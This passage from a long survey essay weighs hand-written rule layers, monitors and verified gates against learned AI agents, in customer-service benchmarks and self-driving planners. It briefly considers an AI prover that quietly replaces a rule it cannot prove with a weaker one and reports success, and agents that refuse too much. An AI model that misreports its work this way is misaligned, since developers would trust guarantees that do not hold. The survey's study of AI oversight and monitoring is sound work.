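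This does not prove that the translation was wrong. The two rules that blocked the most actions, 416 each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before it changes anything. An agent that knew about these rules might have complied and finished its task. Replaying a recording cannot show whether the policy is strict or unusable, because the recorded actions stay the same after a refusal. The rules also go beyond the written policy, because the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further restrictions from the other team's software.

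In field testing, Mondl and colleagues found that friction was a serious problem. They warn that people tend to write overly restrictive policies when the stakes are high, and that developers may respond by switching the protection off. They rely on the language-model judge to prevent this, but report no measurements of how well it does so. Cedar evaluates each request by itself, so rules about the order of actions, such as checking a ticket before cancelling it, need a record of earlier actions from outside Cedar. The researchers leave this to future work.

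### Whether to write the rule down at all

Those who favour authored layers can accept most of these criticisms. They reply that people can read a written rule and dispute it. Anyone who compares the 500-foot formula with the list of phases can see which phases are missing, and adding them would fix the error permanently. People can't read and dispute a network's weights in this way, so they might notice a similar error only when the aircraft did something strange.

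This argument is strong when the person who writes a rule also has the authority to decide what it means. An airline can decide exactly when a ticket counts as partly used, but a car manufacturer cannot settle what "considerate" means, because other road users have a say in it. The argument also weakens as policies grow, since few people will read hundreds of rules closely. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years of work.

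Advocates of learned agents reply that no list of rules can fully describe competent behaviour. A driving instructor can recognise considerate driving without defining it, and a network trained on good driving may learn distinctions that nobody could write down. The "morally bankrupt" car in the RoTRA tests showed how badly a car can drive while obeying specific rules. But someone still has to specify good behaviour for a learned agent by choosing the training examples or rewards, and a poor choice there is harder to find than a poor formula.

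An experiment could help decide between them. Experts would judge realistic cases without seeing the formal rule or the learned agent's choice. The cases would deliberately include rare ones, because a random sample would miss most exceptions. Researchers would measure how often the experts agreed with one another, with the rule and with the agent. They would need to count wrongful permissions and wrongful refusals separately, because their consequences differ. If the experts disagreed on a fifth of the cases, no formula could match every expert. Hanif Bhuiyan did part of this on a small scale by comparing a formal overtaking rule with expert verdicts.

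How well written rules capture what was meant will probably differ between domains. They should do well for bookings, payments and file access, because the important terms correspond to database entries and the organisation can settle most disputes about them. In driving, a rule for stopping at a red light is easy to write, but consideration is better judged by watching how the car treats other people, so both approaches are needed. Emergencies in the air are the hardest case, because the right action may be to break a rule and such events are too rare to provide many test cases. That is a good reason to keep the remote pilot, who Webster and colleagues assume can take control of VEC123 at any time.

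## Whether a restricted agent can still finish its tasks

Even a rule that captures exactly what its author meant can leave an agent with nothing useful to do. Critics of wrapping language models in rules expect this to be common, because the monitor blocks bad actions but the agent fails to find good ones to replace them. Two experiments from 2026 seem to have opposite results on this question.

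### Overall, safe and unsafe success

For each of *n* runs, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the agent reached the correct final state and 0 if not, and let *v*ᵢ be 1 if it broke a rule on the way and 0 if not. Then:

- the overall success rate is Σ*x*ᵢ / *n*;
- the safe success rate is Σ*x*ᵢ(1 − *v*ᵢ) / *n*;
- the unsafe success rate is the difference between them.

Conformance is 1 − Σ*v*ᵢ / *n*, which does not depend on whether the agent finished anything. Here is an example with invented numbers, for an airline's agent that handles 100 requests and often skips the identity check:

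| | Conformance | Overall success | Safe success | Unsafe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 42% | 40% | 2% | 38% |
| Monitor; the agent never recovers from a block | 100% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Monitor; the agent recovers from half its blocks | 100% | 31% | 31% | 0% |

The monitor works perfectly in both of the last two rows, and only the agent's response to a block differs. In general, safe success with a perfect monitor is

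*s* + *rb* − *f*

where *s* is the share of runs that would have succeeded safely anyway, *b* is the share in which the monitor blocks a real violation, *r* is the fraction of those that the agent still finishes, and *f* is the share of runs that would have succeeded safely but fail because of a mistaken block. In the last row, this is 2% + ½ × 58% − 0 = 31%.

A test in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) is close to the middle row. LeanGuard is a monitor whose rules are written in Lean. The test ran agents on a benchmark of attacks and let them read customers' records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents did as well as before on telecom tasks, which rarely required changing anything.

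### A verifier that blocked a lot and changed little

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark used to test Agent-C. Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times with each of three designs, for 2,970 runs in all. In the simplest design, the model acted alone. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action, and in one of these the checker's instructions included the company's rules.

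When the checker rejected an action, the agent received the reason and tried again. After three rejections in a turn, the system carried out the last proposed action anyway. The checker is therefore a weaker safeguard than the monitors in the transfer result, which never let a rejected action through.

| Model and tasks | Overall success, alone | Safe success, alone | Overall, with rule checker | Safe, with rule checker |
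|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

On retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, mediation stopped 94% of non-compliant actions, but almost no runs succeeded safely. The highest safe success rate in any setting was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with a checker that had not been given the rules.

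The table shows that safe success was close to zero without a checker and the same or slightly higher with one. This contradicts the study's title, which suggests that checking reduced safe successes, and the claim "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate), which Dantas and colleagues list among the field's main claims. The clearest drawback was extra computation, since the designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

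The checker stopped 94% of bad actions, yet nearly every successful run still broke a rule. Some checks relied on data the model supplied, so an action could pass the checker and still count as a violation when a script audited the run. In terms of the transfer result, the system lacked trusted records.

Agents rarely succeeded after a block, but they rarely succeeded without one either. GPT-OSS-20B with the rule checker succeeded in about 21% of airline runs that had a block of the more general kind, and neither model completed a retail task after a block on safety grounds. Across all runs with a checker, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong and 18.7% when the checker rejected something but no tool returned an error. The gap is small, though both figures include unsafe successes and the blocked runs may have been harder.

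The agents also usually didn't get stuck in repeated rejections. More than 95% of rejections were not followed by another in the same turn, and only 28 runs reached the limit of three. Allowing longer conversations did not help much either. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 added nothing. The same model had scored about 21% on retail tasks in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the simulated customers, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

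### Four checks that raised success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's software in these tasks carries out any properly formed request, even one the company's policy forbids. When GPT-4o-mini worked alone, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without an error message.

They added four short programs, called gates, that read the database before each change and reject the change if it breaks a rule. For GPT-4o-mini, overall success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. With new random seeds and 750 runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

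Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by five points, which could be chance.

Reddy and colleagues also checked whether each block was right, by asking whether the benchmark's reference solution avoids the blocked action:

| Gate | What it blocks | Blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation that does not qualify | 161 | 100% |
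| Read first | Changing a record the agent has not looked at | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags, or removing them | 42 | 5% |
| Passengers | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The paper attributes nearly all of the 12-point gain in success to the cancellation gate. In an audit that removed each of the five gates in turn, success fell only when the cancellation gate was removed, and rose by three to six points when any other gate was. But removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only two points, much less than 12. The audit is therefore better evidence about which gate helped than about how much it helped.

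With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Nobody has repeated this test. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be very small. The gates blocked at least one change in 43 of 250 runs, so even a much stronger model still attempted forbidden changes.

### Why the two results differ

| | Verifier-tax study | Deterministic-gates study |
|---|---|---|
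| Agents | GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | Airline and retail | Airline, with corrected reference answers |
| Checker | The same model, working from text | Programs that read the database |
| After repeated blocks | The last proposal goes ahead | The block stands |
| What a blocked agent is told | The reason | The reason |
| Main measure | Safe success | Overall success |

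The headline figures differ partly because they measure different things. But the results also differ on overall success, which both studies report. It changed by between −3.4 and +0.6 points with the rule checker and rose by 12.4 points with the gates.

The information the checker could read probably matters more. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. A program that looks up the booking is unaffected by what the customer says. The agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, and at most once in 16 without them.

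Both systems gave reasons for blocking an action, so the reasons cannot explain the difference between them. They may still have contributed to the gates' success, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a block without an explanation. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to write them. The gates showed no benefit on eight retail tasks, where the shop's software already rejects many forbidden changes. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, partly because a faulty gate blocked corrected requests.

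### When refusing is the right answer

A higher average score does not show that a restricted agent can still do the work, because blocking an action can complete a task when the correct outcome is to leave the booking unchanged. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, classify 24 of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks this way. An agent that refused every change could therefore score up to 48%, which is more than GPT-4o-mini scored with its gates.

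Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the verifier-tax figures. Several later experiments test the same question with stronger agents, though not with the strongest models of late 2026. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, come closest, because they report safe success. Their system turns a written policy into gates automatically:

| Agent and tasks | Safe success, no gates | Safe success, gates | Changes per run, no gates | Changes per run, gates |
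|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, airline | 32.4% | 47.6% | 1.41 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B, retail | 41.0% | 47.8% | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, airline | 18.4% | 46.8% | 1.65 | 0.11 |

Llama's result is probably the least useful of the three, although it looks like the best. With the gates, Llama made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so at least three-quarters of its successes came from runs in which it changed nothing.

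The retail result is better evidence that an agent can work within rules, because Gemma made almost as many changes with the gates as without them. Its overall success fell only slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%, while most of its unsafe successes disappeared. The gain in safe success is smaller if the policy is read as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several announced changes. On that reading, safe success was already 47.1% without the gates, and they raised it by less than a percentage point.

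Kang and colleagues separate the two kinds of airline task, which neither of the original studies did. With GPT-5.4, average success was:

| Safeguard | Tasks to refuse | Tasks that need a change | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| ToolGuard: code that checks each change | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| PolicyGuard: a language model that checks each change | 100% | 44.2% | 71.0% |
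| PolicyGuide: a language model that names the next step | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

The critics' strongest evidence is the ToolGuard row, where the code made the agent better at refusing but halved its success at everything else. PolicyGuide improved both, so following rules does not necessarily cause that loss.

### Whether any permitted route exists

Some blocked agents can't finish their tasks because the rules make it impossible. In developing *NOMOS*, Yu and colleagues found that a language model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so no agent, however capable, could have finished a task.

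The system catches such errors by checking each rule against the list of tools before deployment. With these checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work as intended. Some rules permanently blocked actions, while others never took effect.

An agent can miss a permitted way to finish its task. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes an agent that tried to change the flights on a basic-economy ticket and was correctly blocked by a gate. The agent could have upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights, as the reference solution does. But one of the *NOMOS* rules blocked cabin upgrades on basic-economy tickets, even though the policy allows them. That rule would have prevented the agent from finishing the task this way.

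Sankar and colleagues tried to find permitted alternatives to denied actions automatically. Of the 1,613 actions that LeanGuard's policy denied on τ²-bench, 252 were denied because of a particular value, such as the wrong payment method. For 88 of these, a search in Lean found a similar action and proved that the policy allowed it, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so its benefit to an agent in use is not yet known. A permitted action may also differ from what the customer wants, and a person must define which edits are acceptable.

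### What to tell a blocked agent

When a permitted route exists, the agent has to find it. Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals from LeanGuard with refusals that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Across five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, overall success was 72.7% without LeanGuard, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with hints. Agents eventually carried out 5.5% of the denied actions properly after a bare refusal and 9.1% after a hint. The rest were not all failures, because many of those actions should never have been carried out.

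Error messages that name the next step seem to help most when the obstacle lies outside the agent's own request. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), agents that lacked a permission and were told only the cause gave up in at least 89% of trials. The message "Please re-authorize to continue" raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%. When the agent had used a wrong unit or format, the message's wording made almost no difference. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a similar result: naming the violated property and the tools available for recovery raised success from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

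*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) reports that a small model kept failing even when the refusal message contained the information it needed. One possible reason is that the model copies the failed request, which stays in its context.

PolicyGuide does more than send the agent a message after blocking an action. It turns the company's policy into a graph of steps, and a second language model works out which step comes next before each of the agent's replies. On telecom tasks, which involve long sequences of diagnosis and repair, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 38.4% to 86.6%. Giving the agent the same graph without tracking its position did not help it complete changes more reliably. However, PolicyGuide provides no guarantees. After it intercepts one unauthorised change, it lets the agent repeat the request until the customer's next message,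 and the tracking model can make mistakes.

### What written recovery plans add

A BDI programmer can write down what the agent should do when the obvious action is unavailable. For the rule about partly used tickets, three plans in Gwendolen's notation would be enough:

`+!cancel : { ~B checked } ← check_flights, +!cancel`

`+!cancel : { B checked, ~B flown } ← cancel_booking`

`+!cancel : { B checked, B flown } ← explain_refusal, transfer`

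If the agent has not checked the flights, it checks them and takes up the goal again. If the customer has flown none of them, it cancels. Otherwise it explains why it can't and transfers the customer to a person. Exactly one guard holds in every case, so the agent always has a next step. Assuming that the check always returns an answer and the other steps work, a model checker could prove

□(**G** cancel → ◇(**A** cancel_booking ∨ **A** transfer))

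Whenever the agent has the goal of cancelling, it eventually cancels or transfers the customer. A monitor that only blocks actions could enforce the rule about flown tickets, but it could not guarantee this liveness property.

The same plans could run when a monitor blocks an action. If it blocks a cancellation, for example, hand-written code could run the missing check and return the result to the model, or make the transfer itself after a second failure. Someone would have to write a recovery plan for each rule, but that is far less work than writing a plan for each thing a customer might ask. LeanGuard's policies for airline, retail and telecom tasks contain 45 rules in total. In its tests, 338 of the blocked calls were changes that the customer had not confirmed, and the recovery for all of those is to ask the customer to confirm. PolicyGuide's results suggest that this kind of help would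 raise safe success, but they are only indirect evidence for verified recovery plans because PolicyGuide's steps come from a language model.

A transfer to a person is also not a success for a customer who wanted a cancellation, unless the request should have been refused. A company could satisfy the property above by transferring everyone, so it would also need to measure safe success, including a separate measurement for the requests it should grant.

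Recovery plans can also have gaps, as the satellite's did for some sequences of faults. A monitor's recovery code might similarly fail to handle a customer who withdraws consent halfway through a change, or a database that stops responding during the check.

A different problem arises when the system is already unsafe. Suppose two power lines are overloaded and an agent can relieve only one at a time. A monitor that allows only actions with a safe result would reject the first step, because the other line would still be overloaded. *SiLR* (2026) argues that a gate must then judge whether an action makes acceptable progress towards safety, even if the result is not yet safe. The transfer result does not cover this case, because its proof starts from a run that has not yet broken a rule. The satellite's agent, by contrast, had plans for returning to its path.

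## Whether hand-written decision layers can compete with open-ended agents

A verified agent prevents no harm if customers all choose a more capable unverified one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fully hand-written agent prevents 90% of harmful errors but only 5% of customers accept its limits, while a veto on a language model's actions prevents 50% of harmful errors and 80% of customers accept it. If all customers face similar risks, the hand-written agent prevents 4.5% of harmful errors across all customers and the veto prevents 40%.

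Someone who recommends a hand-written decision layer may be making any of three claims:

- it can make all of a system's choices;
- it can make the few critical choices and leave the rest to learned components;
- it can veto bad choices without making any itself.

Fisher told Muehlhauser that he had only anecdotal evidence of how common layered designs were, though aerospace and car engineers had given him the impression that their use was growing. He also saw roboticists adding "governors" that assess an action before the robot takes it, and suggested that a governor could count as another high-level agent. But blocking a bad action takes much less skill than finding a good one, so the success of governors is weak evidence that hand-written code can do both.

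### The simple planner that won in 2023

Driving is a good test of the claim that hand-written code can make every choice, because researchers have run hand-written and learned planners on the same scenarios. The nuPlan simulator turns 1,300 hours of recorded driving into 15-second scenarios. In an open-loop test, the planner only predicts what the human driver did next. In a closed-loop test, it controls the car, and causing a collision usually reduces its score for that scenario to zero. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car in front.

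Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, began with the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for following traffic that was already over twenty years old. It sets a car's acceleration to

*a*(1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²)

where *a* is the acceleration limit, *v* the speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *s*\* the safety margin. Engineers choose the exponent δ by hand. If δ is 4, a car at half its target speed with a gap of twice the margin accelerates at about 69% of its limit. When the gap shrinks to the margin, it brakes gently.

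The PDM-Closed planner combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to produce 15 possible trajectories. It simulates each one for four seconds, assuming everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and picks the one that scores best on traffic-rule compliance, progress and comfort. If even the best trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard.

PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 with reactive traffic and 93 with replayed traffic. The best learned planner scored 72 and 73, lower than the old car-following rule, which scored 77 and 76. The learned planner that best predicted human drivers scored only 54 and 50 when it controlled the car. Dauner and colleagues show how its small errors can accumulate until the car leaves the road.

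The test suited PDM-Closed. The simulator gave it a detailed map and the exact position of every object, and the planner's scoring function closely resembled the benchmark's. PDM-Closed also never changed lanes. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the benchmark's paper, adds that the reactive cars use a similar car-following model, which may give planners based on that model an unfair advantage.

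### What happened to its lead

Learned planners have since caught up on ordinary scenarios. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, compare planners on nuPlan with reactive traffic and on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios with construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers:

| Planner | How it chooses | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
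| FlowDrive | learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | 93.8 | no result |
| FlowDrive\* | learned, with added selection rules | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | picks between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation, without any of the benchmark's data. Its score shows that a learned planner can now beat PDM-Closed on this test without hand-written help.

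The choice of reactive traffic also affected the scores. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule-following cars with cars driven by a model trained on real traffic. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, rose from 68.8 to 75.7. The recorded human driving scored 68.8 among the old simulated cars and 85.9 among the new ones, which suggests that the old cars obstructed normal driving. The new traffic model uses the same general technique as Diffusion Planner, so it may favour that planner slightly. On a random set of scenarios, PDM-Closed still led by 90.6 to 88.5.

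A low score for PDM-Closed on interPlan is weak evidence against hand-written planning in general, because PDM-Closed is only one design. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that benchmarks of rare situations partly measure PDM-Closed's particular limits, such as its fixed view of the road layout. The paper reports that its planner, RAD, which can replan as the situation changes, clearly outperforms PDM-Closed and recent hybrids.

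### Hand-written planners with imperfect perception

A more serious objection to the 2023 result is that a real car never knows the exact position of every object. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested this with UniAD, a 2023 model that learns both to perceive the road and to plan a path. The study kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. The cars drove through 436 photorealistic scenarios without a detailed map.

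Nine of the sixteen beat UniAD's own planner. The best searches for a path that a car could physically drive, then optimises speed and steering along it. It scored 41.8 against UniAD's 32.0, but its advantage depended on what the other cars did:

| Car added to the scenario | UniAD's planner | Best hand-written planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
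| Driving the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |

The hand-written planner relies on UniAD's forecasts, which don't predict that a car will turn towards it. It also leaves the route more often in turns, because UniAD often misses the branch of the road the planner needs.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the hand-written planner finished the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131 of the 182, both planners hit a car, and either perception or planning could be at fault. The comparison covers only one learned system, and a newer one, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator also ignores the direction of traffic, so it doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane.

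Hand-written planners can therefore still compete in simulation, even with imperfect perception. This is good evidence of performance, but it doesn't provide the assurance of a BDI proof. AJPF needs a small program with a short list of true-or-false inputs, whereas PDM-Closed compares simulated trajectories and Look's best planner runs a numerical optimiser. A programmer can also read PDM-Closed's rules without knowing whether it will hit anything, and it caused 25 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios.

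### How much a veto contributes

Le Large and colleagues separate the benefit of a veto from the benefit of having two planners. In Mosaic, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* each generate a trajectory, and a shared check rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds. A scoring function then chooses between the remaining trajectories. If none remains, the car makes an emergency stop.

Mosaic organises these choices in an arbitration graph, a structure partly inspired by BDI agents. Each planner has a condition that determines when it may make a proposal, much like the guard on a plan.

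| Version | Collisions it caused | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with the check | 17 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive\* with the check | 15 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the check | 16 | 94.2 |

Nearly all the improvement in safety comes from the check. The second planner raises the score because when one planner proposes something dangerous, the other usually has an acceptable alternative. The car needed the emergency stop in only 0.12% of time steps. A second source of proposals can therefore do as much to keep a restricted agent from getting stuck as a better explanation of the refusal.

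The check assumes that other cars keep their current velocity, so it is not a proof. Le Large and colleagues attributed four of the 16 remaining collisions to this assumption and to noisy perception, and the other 12 to faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios where a crash is unavoidable from the start. If they are right, this benchmark can measure little further improvement in safety.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a hybrid with the opposite division of work. PDM-Closed drives in routine situations, and a learned policy takes over when all 15 hand-written trajectories score zero. This may perform well, since the learned policy is more assertive when PDM-Closed has no good option. But it is a poor arrangement for assurance, because the unverified policy takes control at the most dangerous moments and tends to overfit to the opponents in its training.

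### What driverless fleets do

Companies with self-driving cars on the road have mostly settled on a learned driver with some separate limit on its choices. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces trajectories and a separate onboard layer that checks them. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer essential for expanding safely. The layer blocks trajectories that would break traffic laws, exceed physical limits or risk a collision.

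Waymo's layer is good evidence that a veto is useful, but much weaker evidence for hand-written rules. Waymo describes it as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Even if its limits are fixed, a learned component may help determine whether a trajectory stays within them, and a proof about the limits would not cover that step.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also has a collision checker that can intervene (Zoox, 2026). The checker has its own perception, so it may detect a pedestrian the main system missed. This partly addresses the weakness of a monitor that relies on the agent's own beliefs, but Zoox would still have to show that both systems are unlikely to miss the same person.

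Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, writes more of its rules by hand. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, says Aurora encodes firm rules, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants its software must always respect. Its trucks learn the rest from expert drivers. Urmson gives a lane change into a small gap as an example of a decision too subtle for simple rules. A driver behind who slows slightly may be inviting the truck to move in, but the right choice also depends on how close the truck's exit is.

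*AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) explains how Aurora combines written invariants with learning. Software proposes many trajectories, and a model trained on human driving ranks them. Many of the invariants cover very rare events, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way on a motorway. Learning is weakest for these events because expert drivers may never have faced them or may have handled them badly.

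This design is compatible with the hybrid that gives rare situations to the learned policy, although the two seem to conflict, because they address different kinds of rare situations. A rule works well for a rare event when engineers know in advance what the truck must not do. When every option the rules can generate is bad, a person or another system has to find a new one.

Bagnell also points out that nobody can enforce "don't depart the roadway" unless the software represents the roadway. Waymo likewise says explicit representations of objects and roads make its checks possible. A single network that turns camera images straight into steering provides much less information that a checker can use, so the checker needs its own perception system, as in Zoox's design.

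Tesla has moved further towards a single learned system. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its old code for an end-to-end design because it found human values very hard to codify. The article also disputes the common view that Waymo is a collection of hand-written rules. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that Tesla began offering rides without human supervisors in the cars that January. This shows that a company can start a service with a mainly learned driver, but it is little evidence of how safe the service is.

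Competitors' criticisms of this approach deserve some caution because the critics are selling the alternative. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai warns that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. TechCrunch reports that Urmson considers end-to-end systems a liability. Still, Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so its decision to keep a separate check carries some weight.

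### Fixed workflows in software work

In software and office work, the nearest equivalent of a plan library is a workflow whose steps a programmer fixed in advance. Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 with a system called Agentless. For each bug report, it finds the relevant files, narrows the search to particular lines, writes several possible fixes and runs tests to choose one. It fixed 96 of 300 real bugs at an average cost of $0.70, which was better than any open-source agent at the time.

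Agentless's lead over open-ended agents was short-lived. Later in 2024, an updated version fixed 50.8% of a different set of 500 bugs, while OpenHands, an agent that chooses its own steps, fixed 53.0% with the same model. In 2025, mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and gives the model little more than a terminal, reached about 65%. It used a newer model, so its design doesn't account for all of the improvement, but having so little hand-written code did not keep it from performing well.

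These scores are old, and bug fixing suits workflows unusually well because the steps are nearly always the same. A manager might instead ask an agent to find out why sign-ups fell last month and fix the problem. The agent may need to query a database, read customer complaints, change some code or ask a colleague, and the order depends on what it finds along the way. A workflow general enough for this request would have a step such as "investigate", which leaves most of the decisions to the model.

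Checking a complete plan in advance is difficult for the same reason. A coding agent often edits a program, runs the tests and repeats until they pass. Soteria, which verifies a language model's plans before they run, cannot handle such a loop. It can verify a new plan after each failure, but then no single proof covers the whole task. Dantas and colleagues count enforcing safety across whole plans among the most important open problems. A monitor such as Tether avoids this problem for safety rules.

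### What each approach costs

Plans become expensive when requests vary a lot. Suppose an airline receives 10,000 kinds of request, and the *k*th most common kind arrives 1/*k* times as often as the most common. If programmers write one plan for each kind, starting with the most common, the library covers this share of requests:

| Plans written | Requests covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 53% |
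| 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the library adds only about 23 percentage points of coverage. Real plans can share steps, so the work required may be less than this suggests, but the last few requests will always take the most work to cover.

The number of rules a veto needs depends mostly on the number of consequential actions. A rule against cancelling partly used tickets also applies to the customer with the cello, even though nobody wrote a plan for cellos. Such a rule can still lack an exception that a rare case needs, but the result is a wrongful refusal, which the customer is likely to complain about.

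Hand-written code also needs maintenance, and each side says the other's approach becomes hard to maintain. Waymo says that a system of many specialised modules becomes unmaintainable as it grows. Urmson predicts the same for end-to-end systems, because engineers will keep adding patches to fix behaviour such as rolling through stop signs. Torc, which also develops self-driving software, says writing rules takes intensive manual work, but it values hand-coded rules because they are easier to interpret and verify. Verified code must also be checked again after each change, which can be slow, as it was for VEC123.

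Learned systems also require a lot of recurring safety work. Zoox updates its safety case before every software release, hardware change or operational change that affects safety. It searches simulations for conditions that cause crashes, replays real drives through the new software and stages some situations on closed courses. It tests rare emergencies separately because they hardly affect its estimated crash rate. The Next Web (2026) notes that Zoox does not disclose its fleet's current crash rate, so outsiders cannot judge how effective this testing has been.

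### When AI writes the rules and the proofs

Fisher told Muehlhauser that verifying very large agents was probably infeasible because formal verification took so much effort. He had good reason to think so at the time. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years, including work on the proof tools.

Language models have begun to reduce this effort, for instance by helping to write Tether's proofs and drafting Soteria's rules. Neither project measured how long the same work would have taken without AI, so it is uncertain how much time they saved.

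Writing proofs is an unusually safe job to give to an AI, because a small program within Lean checks every step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake. A developer doesn't need to trust the AI or read the proof, but someone has to read the statement it proves.

For example, an airline wants to ensure that nobody gets back more than they paid. An AI might write and prove

for every refund *r*, amount(*r*) ≤ price paid

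A customer who paid $100 could then receive two refunds of $100 without breaking the rule. The airline needed

Σ amount(*r*) ≤ price paid

where the sum covers all refunds for that ticket. Lean would accept correct proofs of both statements, and nothing in the incorrect rule would alert it to the airline's real aim.

The danger is greater if the same AI writes the rule, the code and the proof. If it can't prove the rule about the total, it could switch to the rule about single refunds and report success. A developer can prevent this by finalizing the rules before the AI starts on the proof, and by testing them on runs with a known answer. For example, a run with two full refunds should fail, and one with two half refunds should pass. These tests catch only mistakes that someone has thought of, and the airline still has to decide whether a $20 voucher for a delayed flight counts as a refund.

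Faster proofs also don't reduce the other work. Suppose a project needs ten days to agree on the rules, five to write the code and 85 to prove it correct. If AI cuts the proof to one day, the project takes 16 days instead of 100, and more than 60% of that time goes to agreeing on the rules. Speeding up the proof further would save at most one more day.

Even so, this could revive the most ambitious of the three claims. An AI might write 1,000 plans for an airline, prove that they all satisfy the same 20 rules, and redo the proofs whenever a plan changed. People would need to review the 20 rules closely but not the 1,000 plans. The rules would have to require useful results as well as forbid harmful ones. In the example above, 1,000 plans would still cover only 76% of requests, so a language model might have to handle the rest, subject to a veto.

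### Which claim fits which kind of work

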